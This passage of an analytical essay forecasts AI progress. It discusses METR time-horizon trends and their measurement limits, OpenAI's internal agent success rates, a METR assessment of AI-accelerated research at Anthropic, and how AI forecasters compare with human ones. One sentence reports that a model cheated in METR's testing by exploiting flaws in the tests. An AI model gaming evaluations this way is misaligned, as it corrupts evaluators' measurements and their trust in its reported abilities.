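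Which rule applies depends on how a model solves harder problems. A model that has learned a reliable procedure can repeat it for longer, using compute that need not rise much faster than the length of the task. If the model instead relies on rare lucky attempts, it also uses compute on all the failed ones. More training compute can reduce the compute needed at test time, since a better-trained model fails less often.

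### What each view predicts

If imitation stops at the level of the imitated, progress should level off near the best people in subjects that models learn mainly from human text. If models surpass their sources by pooling them, they should get somewhat further, perhaps to the level of a well-run team whose members correct each other's mistakes. If longer computation is the main route, models should keep solving harder problems, but the newest achievements should be expensive. If progress beyond human level depends on reward, models should advance faster in mathematics and programming than in subjects where nobody can check an answer quickly.

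METR's trend tracks success on longer tasks, but it can't test the prediction that models will plateau near the level of the best people. Its tasks are ones that people can do, so a model's horizon could grow from hours to months without the model doing anything that a good engineer couldn't do with enough time. Results on open mathematics problems are better evidence of whether models can surpass people.

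The horizons are also reaching the limit of what METR can measure. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the results depend more on choices in the analysis as models complete most of the tasks. Correcting one mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests so often that the result depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

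*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, which changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too long or too short. If horizons double every four months, an error that large moves a predicted date by about five months. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

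On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This fits the prediction that progress depends on verifiers. But a gap at one point in time doesn't show that judgement has stopped improving, and models may also have had less practice at such tasks.

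*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models on long professional tasks in 11 fields, and the best scored 12 percent. Every model scored zero in law, and only one scored above zero in finance (Tamindir, *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, 2026). The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cost about $51 per task, while Gemini 4 Carbon scored 10.9 percent for about $16. That is a high price for a small improvement, as the view based on longer computation predicts. But safety filters blocked some models' work in three fields, which distorts the comparison, and the zero scores may partly reflect strict marking.

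### Benchmarks and real research

Internal data from AI companies show how well agents do on real work rather than tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 to 46 percent on two- to four-hour research tasks and from 13 to 35 percent on four- to eight-hour ones. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March.

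Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that agents have improved much more slowly at real work than forecasts based on benchmarks predicted. He calculates that they are 80 percent reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extending METR's results to newer models using a general index of AI ability gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of this gap arises because a specialist may finish a task up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers METR uses, but Naam points out that the gap is much larger than that.

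Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's four figures suggests why the two accounts sound so different. The 50 percent horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling roughly every five months, while the 80 percent horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. This is a rough calculation from two bands of task length, and the 80 percent figure lies well outside them. If it is right, the agents have become much more likely to succeed at long tasks but hardly more dependable on short ones. The 50 percent trend matters more for forecasting when AI could make a discovery, because one success in several attempts may be enough, while the 80 percent trend matters more for forecasting when companies could leave AI unsupervised.

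OpenAI's figures also complicate the view that AI progress depends on verifiers. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Software can usually test code, so a verifier alone doesn't make a task easy for AI.

AI could also change the trend by speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of access to the company. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on easily measured tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help accounted for about 80 percent of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check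 these estimates. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which greater spending and other inputs explain much of the increase.

The assessment has already led some forecasters to revise their views. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says he now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner, but he is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of compute for experiments could still hold it back. Faster research on checkable tasks also may not produce models that do better where answers are hard to check.

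### AI systems that forecast world events

Predicting elections, wars and economic figures is a useful test case because a model can learn from actual outcomes, as it can with the weather, so human skill need not limit it. But some events may be too unpredictable for a model to forecast much better than the best people do.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, separates these two limits. Suppose an event has probability $p$ given everything anyone could know beforehand, and a forecaster says $q$. The average score, where lower is better, is

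$$(q - p)^2 + p(1 - p)$$

The first term is the forecaster's error, and the second is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. If $p$ is 0.7 and the forecaster says 0.6, the score is 0.22, of which only 0.01 is avoidable. But nobody knows $p$, and what looks like chance to people may be predictable to a better forecaster.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared AI and human forecasters in mid-2026 in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On a scale from the forecasting site Metaculus, he put the best AI systems at about 31 and professional human forecasters at about 36, with AI gaining 0.9 points a month. Humans took the first two places in the spring Metaculus Cup, and an AI system came third. The founder of one company said its system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market. Alexander suggests that, even if this is true, much of the profit came from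 speed, since AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week.

Alexander quotes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because people are already close to the limit. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters at about 70 percent. Part of the case against him is a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 percent on American football and 6 percent on film revenues. Alexander replies that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues try to match teams evenly. Good forecasters improve on a simple baseline by about 0.04 Brier points in sport, but by 0.13 on Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics.

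Alexander uses three comparisons to guess where the limit lies. If AI improves on the best people by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models, it will level off at a score of about 56, on a scale where perfect forecasts score about 100. If it improves by as much as an elite team called Samotsvety improved on ordinary professionals, the limit is about 65. If its lead over people matches its lead in chess, the limit is about 85. The chess comparison is the weakest because chess has no hidden information or chance, so a large lead there is little evidence of how predictable a war is. Alexander also admits that some of the scores come from rough arithmetic done with AI help.

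Even these gains would look small on a single question. If a market gives a 50 percent chance to an event that later happens, AI systems with those scores would give it 54, 56 or 62 percent on average.

Alexander expects a decisive answer within two years, but his own trend suggests that this is optimistic. At 0.9 points a month, the best systems would score about 53 by mid-2028, which is above his estimate of 40 to 50 for the best human team but below the lowest of his three limits. Two more years could therefore show whether AI passes the best people, but not how far beyond them it can go.

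He also suggests that a plateau at human level in forecasting would be evidence of a similar limit in other skills, such as research. That inference is weak, because forecasting accuracy could level off because events are unpredictable, and mathematical proofs involve no such uncertainty. Researchers could look for the cause by checking whether independently built systems converge on the same probabilities, and whether more compute or averaging the systems' forecasts still improves accuracy. If accuracy keeps improving, the unpredictability of events is not yet what limits it.

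### What should move a forecaster by late 2028

| Observation | How forecasts should change |
|---|---|
| Horizons keep doubling about every four months, and AI's cost stays a steady share of the human cost | Earlier dates for both first success and wide use |
| Horizons keep doubling, but AI's cost rises as a share of the human cost | Later dates for wide use, with little change for first success |
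| The doubling time grows to a year or more despite heavy spending on reinforcement learning | Later dates, and longer training tasks in Cotra's formula |
| Models do well at legal work or research design after training only in subjects with verifiers | Earlier dates for subjects without verifiers |
| Models improve quickly at checkable tasks but hardly at all at judgement | Separate forecasts, with later dates for subjects without verifiers |
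| Agents' 80 percent horizon in real work starts to grow as fast as their 50 percent horizon | Earlier dates for unsupervised use |
| AI forecasters clearly beat the best human teams on geopolitics over several hundred questions | Less weight on a plateau near the best people |
| AI forecasters level off near the best human teams | Little change for other subjects, unless more compute and pooling still improve their forecasts |

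A slowdown in 2027 would be hard to interpret by itself. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, because developers can scale up reinforcement learning quickly only while it uses a small share of their compute. Even with a slowdown of this kind, AI could still reach month-long tasks within a few years.

Developers could provide much better evidence by publishing the longest tasks they used in training. If a model trained only on tasks of up to a day could complete week-long ones at a reasonable cost, forecasters would have good reason to use a short horizon in Cotra's formula and to extend METR's trend with more confidence. If each increase in horizon came only after training on tasks of the new length, forecasters should expect the horizon to grow more slowly as longer tasks become harder to supply.
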